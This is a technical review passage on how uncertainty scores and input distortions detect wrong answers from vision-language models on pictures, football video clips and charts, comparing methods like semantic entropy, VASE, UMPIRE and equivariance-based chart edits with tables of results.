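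An uncertainty score can change when a picture is distorted without showing whether the distortion made the answer wrong. Wang and colleagues used computer-generated scenes with known answers and looked at questions that a model had answered correctly before the distortion. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, made 41% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about object attributes wrong. The increase in uncertainty separated the answers that became wrong from the others with a median ROC-AUC of only 0.60 across models, scores and distortions. The distorted picture's uncertainty score alone reached 0.69. Subtracting the original picture's score apparently removes useful information about how hard the question was.

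These results don't show whether the scores can locate the source of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues compared each type of problem only with clean cases, and they leave telling the types apart to future work. VL-Uncertainty can't locate the source because its single score combines the effects of changing the picture and the question. Separate scores for noisy pictures and reworded questions might help. If answers varied only with the noise, the user could take another photograph, and if they varied only with the wording, the user could rephrase the question. Refusals would still be a problem, because a model that always refuses to answer about a poor photograph gives the same response whether the picture or the question is changed.

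### Cheaper scores and larger models

Resampling isn't the only competitor. Seifi and colleagues also tested scores that need only one further pass through the model. One takes the highest next-token entropy in an answer sampled at a temperature of 1. Another, called P(true), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability that the model assigns to "true". They also tested kernel language entropy (KLE), which works on the same ten clean answers as semantic entropy but uses graded links between answers instead of fixed clusters. Average ROC-AUCs over the twelve models were:

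| Score | Passes through the model | Short answers | Single sentences | Long answers | All benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| SE | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 11 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| KLE | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

KLE improved on semantic entropy by 0.03 without any distorted pictures. Seifi and colleagues did better still with less computation. They used token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones, and also flagged any question that the model declined to answer when told it could say "unknown". This combination reached 0.79 with three passes.

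P(true) improved with model size. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters, 0.71 for those with 7 or 8 billion, and 0.75 for those with 26 to 72 billion. KLE stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. For larger models, asking once whether the answer is true may therefore work as well as sampling ten more answers. When Seifi and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence as a number, 81% of the usable replies gave the maximum, and the average ROC-AUC was only 0.60. P(true) also requires token probabilities, so someone who receives only text from a commercial model may still have to compare several answers.

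Even the best of these scores leave many errors undetected. Suppose a user wants at most 20% of the accepted answers to be wrong. On average, the models were right 61% of the time, so a perfect score would let the user accept 76 of 100 answers, 61 of them right and 15 wrong. The user could accept only 41 with VL-Uncertainty or semantic entropy, and 46 with KLE. Seifi and colleagues conclude that no method they tested is ready for safety-critical uses.

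It is uncertain how far these results apply to newer models. HEDGE and Visual Semantic Entropy used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Seifi and colleagues tested a 72-billion-parameter model, but it was Qwen2-VL, from 2024, and the largest newer Qwen3-VL model they tested has 32 billion. VLM-UQBench includes 2026 models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemma 4, but on VizWiz it tests for problem inputs, not wrong answers. Mild noise without rewording, the version with the best results so far, has been tested for error detection mainly by the researchers who proposed it, on small models. If newer models are less sensitive to noise or make fewer borderline mistakes, their wrong answers may change less often, and the gain over resampling could shrink.

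## How well does it find wrong answers about video?

A model can be wrong about a video in more ways than about a single picture. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these errors and divides them into distortion and fabrication. In a distortion, the model recognises the people and objects but gets the order, duration or number of events wrong, or mistakes one person for another. For example, it might put a foul after the resulting free kick. In a fabrication, the model reports something the video doesn't show, perhaps because such things usually happen in that setting or because the sound suggests it. For example, it might answer "goal" because the crowd roars.

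Brightness changes and noise leave the frames in their original order, so they are more likely to reveal the model's uncertainty about what the frames show than about when things happened.

### Football clips

For VideoHEDGE, Gautam and colleagues randomly sampled 490 clips, each with a single labelled event, from their football dataset, SoccerChat. They describe the sample as 1,460 question instances, and their tables contain 1,460 answers for each of two tasks, naming the key event and answering an open-ended question.

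They tested three models with 7 billion parameters: Qwen2-VL, the newer Qwen2.5-VL, and a version of Qwen2-VL fine-tuned on SoccerChat. The judge was Qwen3-30B-A3B, the language model that also labelled the answers in HEDGE. The ROC-AUCs, apparently from ten answers to the original clip and ten to distorted copies, were:

| Model and task | Clusters | SE | RadFlag | VASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, events | embedding | 0.464 | 0.485 | 0.470 |
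| Qwen2-VL, events | NLI | 0.495 | 0.504 | 0.577 |
| Qwen2-VL, questions | embedding | 0.550 | 0.548 | 0.624 |
| Qwen2-VL, questions | NLI | 0.558 | 0.555 | 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, events | embedding | 0.627 | 0.611 | 0.644 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, events | NLI | 0.618 | 0.593 | 0.621 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, questions | embedding | 0.579 | 0.593 | 0.587 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, questions | NLI | 0.595 | 0.579 | 0.640 |
| Fine-tuned, events | embedding | 0.513 | 0.516 | 0.654 |
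| Fine-tuned, events | NLI | 0.532 | 0.531 | 0.635 |
| Fine-tuned, questions | embedding | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.623 |
| Fine-tuned, questions | NLI | 0.514 | 0.512 | 0.631 |

VASE was the best score in ten of the twelve settings, although the abstract describes it as consistently the best. RadFlag did slightly better with Qwen2.5-VL on the open-ended questions, and all three scores were below 0.5 for Qwen2-VL on events with embedding clusters. A ROC-AUC of 0.470 means wrong answers tended to get slightly lower uncertainty than right ones, although a result this close to 0.5 may be chance. In the other eleven settings, VASE was between 0.577 and 0.654.

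VASE's lead over SE varied by model. Averaged over tasks and clustering methods, it was 0.115 with the fine-tuned model, 0.058 with Qwen2-VL and 0.018 with Qwen2.5-VL. The lead with Qwen2.5-VL was about as small as the one on medical images.

Gautam and colleagues suggest that SE can fail because a model confidently repeats the same wrong answer, following a language prior. A ROC-AUC near 0.5 fits this explanation, but it would also occur if the answers varied a lot, and by the same amount whether the model was right or wrong.

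Fine-tuning reduced the share of wrong answers much more than it improved their detection. Across both tasks, 88% of Qwen2-VL's answers were wrong, compared with 84% for Qwen2.5-VL and 47% for the fine-tuned model. On the open-ended questions, VASE's ROC-AUC was almost the same before and after fine-tuning (0.624 and 0.623 with embeddings, 0.630 and 0.631 with NLI). On events, it rose from 0.470 to 0.654 with embeddings and from 0.577 to 0.635 with NLI, but the fine-tuned model scored only slightly higher than Qwen2.5-VL. The paper calls these gains in calibration, although ROC-AUC measures only ranking.

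Fine-tuning Qwen2-VL would help a user far more than filtering out its uncertain answers. Suppose 88% of the answers are wrong, the ROC-AUC is 0.62, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance. If the user keeps only the least uncertain fifth of the answers, about 81% of those will still be wrong. The fine-tuned model was wrong only 47% of the time with no answers rejected.

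### Weaknesses of the football test

Nobody checked the judge's labels by hand, and Gautam and colleagues leave that to future work. The judge sees only text, which is a particular problem for questions about teams. The models identify teams by jersey colour, so the judge is supposed to accept a colour in place of a team name if both refer to the same side. But if the reference answer names a club and the model answers "the red team", the judge may be unable to tell which club wore red.

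Labelling errors could make the scores look worse than they are. If half the answers are wrong, the true ROC-AUC is 0.70, and the judge mislabels a random tenth of the answers, the measured ROC-AUC falls to about 0.66. Errors that depend on the wording of an answer could raise or lower the measured value.

The embedding results also depend on a clustering threshold chosen using the labels. For each setting, the researchers picked the threshold that gave SE its highest ROC-AUC on the open-ended questions, then used it for the other scores and for the event task. The method description mentions a validation split, but it's unclear from the evaluation section whether the threshold was chosen on separate questions. If this choice inflated the results, it would mainly have helped SE, so it can't easily explain VASE's lead.

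The paper gives two counts of the fine-tuned model's right and wrong answers. One passage lists 1,885 wrong and 1,035 right, yet states that right answers outnumber wrong ones. Another lists 1,381 wrong and 1,539 right. The tables support the second count, with 567 wrong event labels and 814 wrong answers to open-ended questions, a total of 1,381. The listed frame rate also conflicts with the clip length, since four frames at 0.4 frames per second would take ten seconds and the clips are supposed to last three to six.

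The fine-tuned model may also have seen some of the test clips in training. They are a random subset of the dataset used for fine-tuning, and the paper doesn't mention excluding clips the model was trained on. If there was an overlap, the drop in errors would be partly due to memorisation. The model still got 39% of event labels wrong, so it can't have memorised everything.

The number of answers may make the results look more precise than they are. There are about three event answers per clip, and the event prompt appears to be the same each time. If the answers for each clip are repeats of one question, there are closer to 490 independent cases, and the standard error of a ROC-AUC around 0.65 could be as high as 0.026 instead of 0.015. Differences of 0.02 would then be very weak evidence that one setting is better than another. All the clips also come from one sport, with a short list of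 events and a familiar camera view, so the results may not hold for surveillance footage or cooking videos.

### What does a ROC-AUC of 0.65 mean in practice?

Suppose a newsroom wants to catch 80% of the fine-tuned model's wrong event labels. If the scores of right and wrong answers are again normally distributed with equal variance, the distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is

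$$d=\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ROC-AUC}).$$

The threshold that catches 80% of wrong answers then flags a share $\Phi(0.84-d)$ of the right ones. With 567 wrong and 893 right labels, this gives:

| ROC-AUC | Right labels flagged | Wrong labels among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 80% | 39% |
| 0.65 (about VASE's best here) | 62% | 25% |
| 0.89 (HEDGE's best on endoscopy pictures) | 19% | 13% |

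At 0.65, an editor would have to check about 1,004 of the 1,460 labels, and 551 of those checked would be right. A quarter of the unchecked labels would still be wrong. At 0.89, the editor would check about 620 labels.

A newsroom with less time might check only the most uncertain fifth of the labels. At a ROC-AUC of 0.65, that would catch about 30% of the wrong labels, compared with 20% if the editor picked labels at random. This helps, but about 70% of the wrong labels would remain, far too many to publish the rest unchecked.

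Actual scores don't follow smooth normal curves. Many clips may get the same score because all the answers agree, and a threshold must then flag all of these clips or none. The editor might have to choose between catching, say, 60% of the wrong labels and catching all of them.

### Fewer frames and smaller pictures

As described earlier, the number of frames had little effect on how many answers the judge accepted from the fine-tuned model. Gautam and colleagues also measured how well VASE detected wrong answers at each setting, using embedding clusters:

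| Frames | Events right | Events, VASE | Questions right | Questions, VASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 0.626 | 45% | 0.608 |
| 8 | 60% | 0.526 | 45% | 0.552 |
| 12 | 60% | 0.614 | 44% | 0.636 |
| 16 | 61% | 0.652 | 43% | 0.637 |
| 20 | 60% | 0.618 | 44% | 0.649 |
| 24 | 61% | 0.654 | 44% | 0.623 |
| 30 | 60% | 0.602 | 43% | 0.612 |

Detection shows no clear trend with the number of frames, apart from a drop at eight frames in both tasks. It is hard to see why eight frames should be worse than four, especially since accuracy didn't fall. The clustering threshold may be responsible. It was chosen to maximise SE's performance, but SE was near chance at every frame count, so the choice may have been close to arbitrary. A bad threshold at eight frames would have affected VASE in both tasks, because both tasks used the same one.

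Resolution had a much larger effect:

| Approximate resolution | Events right | Events, VASE | Questions right | Questions, VASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 72 | 22% | 0.573 | 23% | 0.576 |
| 256 × 144 | 45% | 0.600 | 33% | 0.621 |
| 416 × 234 | 61% | 0.654 | 44% | 0.623 |
| 528 × 297 | 63% | 0.630 | 46% | 0.628 |
| 656 × 369 | 64% | 0.648 | 48% | 0.647 |

At the lowest resolution, the model made the most mistakes and VASE was worst at finding them. This may be because even right answers are often guesses when the ball is no longer visible, so distorting the video changes them about as easily as wrong ones.

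If the number of frames has little effect on the model because it mostly answers from individual frames, the football results are weak evidence about questions that depend on time, such as whether the defender touched the ball before the attacker fell.

More frames don't help with every question that depends on events, either. *Target-Checked Reliability Score Refinement for Video Question Answering* (Ren and Chandra, 2026) tested three models on 178 questions about videos that contradict common expectations. The models got only 16% to 38% right, and doubling the frames from 8 to 16 changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +1.1 percentage points.

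### Shuffled and reversed videos

Changing the order of the frames tests more directly whether a model uses time. In *INFACT*, Yang, Min and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 models, giving each 16 frames per video. Their benchmark has 9,800 questions. Some can be answered from the video alone, and others require outside knowledge, such as whether the steps of a car repair are in a logical order. For questions that depend on order, they shuffled or reversed the frames, intending to make the original answer wrong. For instance, a wheel that turns clockwise in the original video turns anticlockwise when the frames are reversed.

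They then counted how often a model abandoned an answer that had been right for the original video. The table gives the opposite, the share of right answers that the model kept, averaged over shuffling and reversal. The noise column is for comparison, since a model should keep its answer when the video is only noisy:

| Model | Noise, video questions | Order changed, video questions | Order changed, knowledge questions |
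|---|---|---|---|
| PLLaVA-13B | 81% | 99% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79% | 79% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84% | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 80% | 68% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 46% | 28% |

The 12 open models kept 73% to 99% of their answers to the video questions after the order changed, and eight of them kept all their answers to the knowledge questions. For seven of the 14 models, noise changed a larger share of right answers on the video questions than shuffling did, although the noise test also included questions that don't depend on order.

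The exact zeros for changed answers may arise because many of the knowledge questions ask whether a sequence of steps is correct, with "yes" and "no" as the options. A model that always answers "yes" is right whenever the steps are in order and never changes its answer when they aren't.

Keeping the same answer after the order changes isn't always a mistake. If the question is whether the steps are in the right order and they already weren't, shuffling them again usually leaves "no" as the correct answer. Reversing a video doesn't change how many times a hammer hits the floor. Unless Yang and colleagues removed all such cases, even a perfect model would keep some of its answers. The models did respond to order to some extent. In a separate comparison of seven open models, changing the order altered 14% to 28% of answers to order-sensitive questions and only 4.5% to 9% of answers to other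 questions.

Three people judged 200 noisy videos and found every one still answerable, with the correct answer unchanged. Most studies of distorted inputs lack this human check. Yet noise turned 13% to 27% of the models' right answers to video questions into wrong ones. When so many right answers change, it is harder to separate them from wrong ones with an uncertainty score, which may help explain the low ROC-AUCs for video. Testing this directly would also require counting how often wrong answers changed, but Yang and colleagues followed only the answers that were right at first.

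For the same reason, their results don't show that answers that stay the same after shuffling are more likely to be wrong. They show that many right answers didn't depend on the order of events, even when the question did. Sampling more frames didn't reliably fix this. On 500 of the videos, accuracy mostly levelled off by 16 frames, and sensitivity to order didn't rise consistently between 8 and 32 frames.

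### Stated confidence and refusals

Asking a video model how sure it is doesn't seem to be a good substitute for distorting its input. Yang and colleagues asked eight open models for their confidence on 369 knowledge questions. Of the 888 wrong answers they could analyse, the models stated at least 70% confidence in 90%, and stated low confidence or explicitly expressed doubt in only 4%.

In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) reduced the input to Gemini 2.0 Flash from 18 frames to 6. The model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, and confidence based on its answer probabilities also failed to fall. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence doesn't reflect how much evidence it has. How serious this is depends on how much accuracy fell. In the football test, dropping frames hardly affected accuracy, so unchanged confidence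 would have been appropriate.

Models also rarely decline to answer when given the option. In *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026), three models answered 129 questions about characters' appearance in long videos, with "I cannot determine this from the video" as an extra option. LLaVA-NeXT-Video never chose it, InternVL2 chose it 3.1% of the time, and Qwen 11.6%. Qwen was somewhat more accurate on the questions it answered, but still got half of them wrong.

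Some models are more overconfident than others. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) compares how Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B spread probability over four answer options in a task about finding the right frame. Both had low accuracy. Gemini was overconfident with both text and image options, while Qwen was less confident overall, especially with images.

### Other uncertainty scores for video

In Uncertainty-o, Zhang and colleagues tested distorted inputs on three sets of video questions with the model VideoLLaMA. With both the video and the question altered, the ROC-AUCs were:

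| Questions | Stated confidence | SE | Uncertainty-o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSRVTT-QA | 0.535 | 0.516 | 0.554 |
| MSVD-QA | 0.510 | 0.471 | 0.524 |
| NExT-QA | 0.515 | 0.591 | 0.674 |

Distortion improved on SE each time, by 0.038 to 0.083, but the results on two of the three sets were still close to chance. The NExT-QA result is similar to VASE's best result on football.

Zhang and colleagues also used the score to correct answers. They picked the most uncertain ones, told the model that these might be hallucinations and asked it to revise them. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 67.2% on MSRVTT-QA and from 70.5% to 72.1% on MSVD-QA. But with ROC-AUCs of 0.554 and 0.524, the selected answers were probably not much more likely to be wrong than randomly chosen ones. Much of the gain may have come simply from asking the model to reconsider. Asking it to revise the same number of random answers would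 test this.

Resampling without distortion can work much better than these results suggest. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, sampled answers from LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B on Video-MME, a general video benchmark. SE reached a ROC-AUC of 0.731, and their own score, also called UMPIRE, reached 0.812. For $k$ sampled answers, the score is

$$V=\frac{1}{2k}\log\det\!\left(\Phi\Phi^\top+\epsilon I\right)+\frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i).$$

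Each row of $\Phi$ is the model's internal embedding of one answer, scaled to length 1. The determinant is the squared volume that the embeddings span, apart from a small constant $\epsilon$ that keeps it above zero. For two answers with cosine similarity $c$, it is about $1-c^2$, which is near 0 if the answers mean the same thing and near 1 if they are unrelated. The second term is large if the model gave its answers low probabilities $p_i$, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms.

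So resampling can be useful for video, although it was close to chance for the fine-tuned football model. The studies used different models and questions, and no direct comparison shows whether UMPIRE or VASE works better on the same clips. UMPIRE also needs the model's embeddings and probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. For such models, Lau and colleagues suggest computing both with a smaller open model, which they tested on images.

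The answers were still unreliable despite a ROC-AUC of 0.812. Lau and colleagues measured accuracy on Video-MME while rejecting more and more of the most uncertain answers, and it averaged only 21% across all rejection levels. If a model is wrong most of the time, most of the answers left after rejection can still be wrong, even when the uncertainty score ranks them well.

Ren and Chandra come closest to testing distortions in time. They gave three models four versions of each video: evenly spaced frames, slightly shifted frames, more frames, and frames in reverse order. They recorded the probability of every answer option and trained a small classifier on these probabilities to predict whether the original answer was right. Because the classifier learns from labelled examples, nobody has to decide in advance whether it is a good or bad sign when the answer changes after reversal.

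The method was tested on 963 questions about long videos from HERBench and 911 about short ones from the Perception Test. Accepting only the half of the answers with the best scores gave an error rate about 6.5 percentage points lower than choosing half by the model's own answer probabilities. The method also ranked answers better than seven simpler scores, including how stable a model's answer was across the four versions.

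However, most of the benefit seems to have come from comparing different models. In an earlier experiment on five other datasets, a version of the classifier reduced the average error among accepted answers by 11.6%. When Ren and Chandra replaced the other two models' responses with copies of the model's own, the reduction fell to 3.7%. The method also requires twelve model runs per question and labels for about half of the videos, so it is more useful for a large, uniform collection than for a single clip.

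Checking whether models agree can also miss wrong answers. On the 178 questions about videos that contradict common expectations, all three models gave the same answer 65% of the time, and 85% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

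## When does stability mislead?

A consistent error is a wrong answer that a model repeats under every distortion, such as calling a free kick a "corner kick" in all ten distorted copies. More copies don't help, because a score based on differences between answers can't detect an error that is the same in every copy.

Such errors are easier to study with charts than with football clips, where it is hard to be sure that noise has left the evidence intact. A program draws a chart from a table of numbers, so the correct answer is known, and it stays the same when the program redraws the chart in another style. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, asked three models about eight redrawings of each chart. For 59% to 73% of the charts, depending on the model, the eight answers were not all the same. Changing the plotting library, the software that draws the chart,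 had more than twice as much effect as changing any other aspect of style. A model could therefore look much more stable than it is if it is tested on ten copies that differ only in colour.

The same study gives a condition under which agreement guarantees a right answer. Suppose that, for a given question, no wrong answer accounts for more than $1/L$ of the model's wrong answers. Then no wrong answer can make up more than $1/L$ of all its answers, so an answer with a larger share must be right. With $L=2$, any answer that the model gives more than half the time is right. But if the model always makes the same error when it is wrong, $L=1$, and even a unanimous answer can be wrong.

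Where the most common answer was wrong, the median $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50, which corresponds to thresholds of 67% to 75% agreement. A median can't support a guarantee, because about half of those questions have a smaller $L$, and these are where the model's answers are most likely to be unanimous and wrong.

Training a model to agree with itself can also make it less accurate. Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned a model on its own most common answers across redrawings, and accuracy fell in all five runs, although earlier work on natural images had reported gains from similar training. Their explanation is that rewarding agreement concentrates the model's errors on fewer wrong answers, which makes agreement less informative.

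### Which errors can an edit expose?

In a companion paper, *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) change the data in the chart as well as its style. Doubling every value doubles the correct reading, so the tester knows how the answer should change without knowing the correct answer.

Suppose a model adds 5 to every value it reads, so it answers 25 when the true value is 20:

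| Edit | True value afterwards | Model's new answer | Answer expected from the original 25 | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restyle the chart | 20 | 25 | 25 | no |
| Double the data | 40 | 45 | 50 | yes |
| Add 10 to the data | 30 | 35 | 35 | no |

To generalize this, let $e(a)$ be the model's answer when the correct answer is $a$, and let $\varphi(a)$ be the correct answer after the edit. The model answers $e(\varphi(a))$ for the edited chart, while the tester expects $\varphi(e(a))$. The error escapes exactly when

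$$e(\varphi(a))=\varphi(e(a)),$$

which means that applying the error and the edit in either order gives the same result. Mathematicians say that the two commute. Adding 5 and adding 10 commute, but adding 5 and doubling don't.

Restyling doesn't change the correct answer, so $\varphi(a)=a$ and both sides equal $e(a)$. Every systematic error, meaning one that doesn't depend on the style, therefore passes the test. The same is true of any test that expects no change, such as blurring an image or rewording a question, as long as the error doesn't depend on the blur or the wording. Adding such tests to a set of data edits can't expose any more systematic errors.

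Two edits, multiplying the data by $c\neq1$ and adding $\delta\neq0$, are together enough to expose every error of the form $e(a)=\alpha a+\beta$, in which the model rescales the true value $a$, shifts it, or does both. Multiplying leaves a gap of $\beta(1-c)$ between the model's new answer and the one expected from its original answer, and adding leaves a gap of $\delta(\alpha-1)$. Both gaps are zero only when $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, which is a correct reading.

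Neither doubling the true value nor adding 10 to it is a sufficient test alone. A model that reads every value 25% too high also answers 25 when the true value is 20. It passes the doubling test because it answers 50 for 40, but it fails the adding test because it answers 37.5 for 30 instead of the expected 35.

Each edit also has to be tested separately. Suppose a model answers $1.5a+5$ when the true value is $a$, and a tester doubles the data and adds 10 in a single edit. For a true value of 20, the model answers 35. The edit changes the true value to 50 and the model's answer to 80, which matches the $2\times35+10$ that the tester expects. Doubling alone would have exposed the error, because the model would have answered 65 instead of the expected 70.

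The test has to tolerate small reading errors, and Khanbayov and Kurban allow a 5% difference. A model that adds 5 to the true value answers 205 when that value is 200. When the value is doubled to 400, the model answers 405, which is 1.2% less than twice its first answer (410), so the test misses the error.

### Confusing one label with another

Testers need different edits to detect errors about labels. For example, a bar chart of six countries might show France with the tallest bar, and a model might always read "France" as "Spain" and "Spain" as "France". Asked which country has the tallest bar, the model answers "Spain". If the tester swaps those two labels on the chart, the correct answer becomes "Spain" and the model answers "France". The tester expects "France" too, because making the same swap in the model's original answer turns "Spain" into "France", and so doesn't notice the error.

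Cyclic relabelling instead moves every label along by one place, so France's bar is now labelled Spain, Spain's is labelled Italy, and so on. The tester expects the model's original answer of "Spain" to become "Italy", but the model reads the tallest bar as "France", which exposes the error.

For $m$ labels, there are $m!$ ways to match the labels the model outputs to the true ones. Swapping two labels can't detect any matching that pairs those two with themselves or each other, however the rest are matched. There are $2(m-2)!$ such matchings, compared with $m$ that cyclic relabelling can't detect. With six labels, that is 48 and 6 out of 720, each including the correct matching. Cyclic relabelling leaves fewer undetected whenever there are at least five labels.

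Some sets of swaps can expose every label error, although the paper's abstract claims that none can. The paper's proof covers only swaps of the same pair. Swapping France with Spain in one test and Spain with Italy in another exposes any fixed confusion among those three countries. Four well-chosen swaps are enough for all six countries. Cyclic relabelling is still attractive because a single edit exposes most of these confusions.

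Khanbayov and Kurban compared the two edits on 150 charts with six labels. The swap caught 8 label errors (5%) and cyclic relabelling caught 66 (44%). Relabelling alone caught 60 of these errors, and the swap alone caught 2. This is good evidence that cyclic relabelling works better on these charts. Khanbayov and Kurban also say that the eightfold improvement matches the theory almost exactly, because 48 is eight times 6, but this match is a coincidence. In the theory, 48 is the number of errors the swap misses and 6 is the number cyclic relabelling misses. If all arrangements were equally common, the swap would already catch most errors, so no other edit could catch eight times as many.

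### How many confident errors do data edits catch?

For the main experiments, Khanbayov and Kurban built a benchmark called REND-EQUIV. It pairs restyled charts with edited ones, so both kinds of test use the same underlying data. Each chart had one to three edits. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 900 charts, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL2-8B on 1,500 each. Their Equivariance-Consistency Score (ECS) is the share of edits after which a model's answer changes as it should.

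They were most interested in confidently wrong answers, where at least six of the eight restyled charts produced the same answer but the answer to the original chart was wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 97 of these. How often an edit exposed them depended strongly on the type of edit:

| Edit | Confidently wrong answers exposed |
|---|---|
| Multiply the data | 57 of 64 (89%) |
| Add to the data | 48 of 64 (75%) |
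| Delete the largest value | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Swap two labels | 2 of 31 (6%) |
| Change the axis range | 13 of 97 (13%) |

Changing the axis range shouldn't change the answer, so according to the theory it should expose no systematic errors. The 13% probably comes from errors that weren't perfectly stable. For all three models, the two numerical edits differed from the swap and the axis change by a statistically significant amount.

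The next comparison sets each score's threshold so that it wrongly flags 14% of correct answers:

| Score | Confidently wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|
| ECS | 54% of 97 |
| Token probability | 26% of 97 |
| SE | 26% of 39 |
| Agreement between repeated samples | 23% of 39 |
| Restyling and rewording together | 0 of 10 |

Restyling combined with rewording, a method modelled on VL-Uncertainty, flagged none of the ten errors. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence, because the true rate could still be as high as 26%. The test also used only errors that had already persisted under restyling, and part of the method's score came from the same restyled charts. A fairer test would select consistent errors without using restyling or rewording.

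ECS also did well on the whole set of answers. In the paper's table, its ROC-AUC is 0.881, compared with 0.788 for agreement across restyled charts, although the paper's text says agreement did better. Taking the lower of the two scores for each chart raised the ROC-AUC to 0.906. The same combination reached 0.894 and 0.896 for the other two models.

The average hides a large difference between chart types. ECS flagged all 37 confidently wrong answers about pie charts but only 1 of 30 about grouped bar charts, where the model may have been confusing labels. For 28 of the 97 errors, no edit exposed the mistake.

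### What data edits can't do

The most obvious limit is that someone has to be able to edit the data. Khanbayov and Kurban ran a pilot with published charts from the ChartQA dataset, using a separate model to extract the numbers and a program to redraw them. Extraction succeeded for 218 of 230 suitable charts. When they doubled the values, 47.5% of GPT-4o's answers and 22.0% of Claude Sonnet 4's didn't change as expected. The test can therefore find inconsistencies in published charts, but it doesn't measure how many of the inconsistent answers were wrong.

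For a football clip, the nearest equivalents to doubling the numbers in a table are edits with a known effect on the answer. The complementary inputs that FESTA uses are one option. Another is to mirror the clip and ask which side the corner came from, which should swap "left" and "right", but the answer "corner kick" has no such simple counterpart.

The error also has to stay the same after the edit. Suppose a model always reads the label of the bar to the right of the correct one. France has the tallest bar, Spain is next to it, and the model answers "Spain". After cyclic relabelling, the neighbouring bar is labelled "Italy", and the model answers "Italy". The tester expects this answer given the original one, so the test misses the error, as it would with any other relabelling. The mathematics is correct for a model that confuses particular names, but this model confuses positions. Such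 errors could be one reason cyclic relabelling missed more than half of the label errors.

To see which errors real models make, Khanbayov and Kurban labelled 200 wrong answers by hand, 151 as numerical errors of the form $\alpha a+\beta$ and 49 as label errors. ECS detected 92% of the numerical errors and 30% of the label errors. But any single wrong number fits the numerical form. If the true value is 20, an answer of 25 could come from adding 5, multiplying by 1.25, or guessing. The labels therefore don't show that the model applies the same rule to other values.

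Some of the detection may also have a simpler explanation. Accuracy on charts was 4 to 13 percentage points higher after the largest value was deleted or a constant was added. A model that misreads the original but correctly reads the easier version will fail the test, even if its original error followed no fixed rule. Such failures are still useful for finding errors, but they aren't evidence for the theory.

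The ranking of the edits also depends on the system being tested. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that in an older study of classifiers trained on labelled examples, permuting labels exposed the most faults and rescaling numbers among the fewest, the opposite of their own result. The theory is consistent with both findings, since what an edit exposes depends on which mistakes the system makes. Even on the same charts, swapping labels exposed 52.5% of InternVL2-8B's confident errors, compared with 6.5% and 28.8% for the other two models.

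### Correct answers that change

Instability can also mislead, because a model may change an answer that was right. One cause is a distortion that seems harmless but can change the correct answer. Suppose a cat is half hidden behind a curtain, and a model correctly answers "yes" when asked whether there is a cat. If the question becomes whether the cat is "clearly visible", the model may reasonably say "no".

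Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *UHP Detection*, argue that one number can't capture the different ways in which answers vary. Their method turns a yes-or-no question into a statement, such as "There is a cat in the image", and its denial, "There is no cat in the image". The model judges both as true or false under two kinds of change, which gives four consistency patterns:

| What changes | Statement | Denial |
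|---|---|---|
| The image | Does the model keep accepting or rejecting it? | Does the model keep giving the opposite verdict? |
| The wording | Does the model keep accepting or rejecting it? | Does the model keep giving the opposite verdict? |

For each pattern, the method calculates how often the judgements agree with the original answer and how often they agree with each other. It also calculates the differences between patterns. A small classifier, trained on answers known to be right or wrong, uses these 14 numbers to predict whether the original answer is a hallucination.

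Ezzati and colleagues found that some of InstructBLIP's correct answers were unstable when they reworded the statement, while some of its hallucinations were stable. High stability on the statement was a clearer sign of a hallucination when the model's judgements of the statement's denial conflicted with its original answer. A model that accepts both "There is a cat" and "There is no cat" in every wording is perfectly stable on each but can't be right about both, and it may just tend to answer "true".

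A mismatch doesn't always mean the model misread the picture, though. It may have seen the cat but overlooked the word "no". FESTA avoids negation for this reason. Training a separate classifier for each model can partly compensate, because each classifier can learn how much weight to give that model's mismatches.

Ezzati and colleagues tested three models on AMBER and PhD, two benchmarks for hallucinations, with 2,000 sampled questions from each and a fifth of them held out for testing. The ROC-AUCs were:

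| Questions and model | VL-Uncertainty | Best other method | UHP Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER, InstructBLIP | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| AMBER, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| AMBER, InternVL | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| PhD, InstructBLIP | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| PhD, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| PhD, InternVL | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

UHP Detection did best in five of the six cases. On AMBER, comparing the patterns with each other raised the ROC-AUC from 0.62 to 0.78 for InstructBLIP, but only from 0.82 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-VL.

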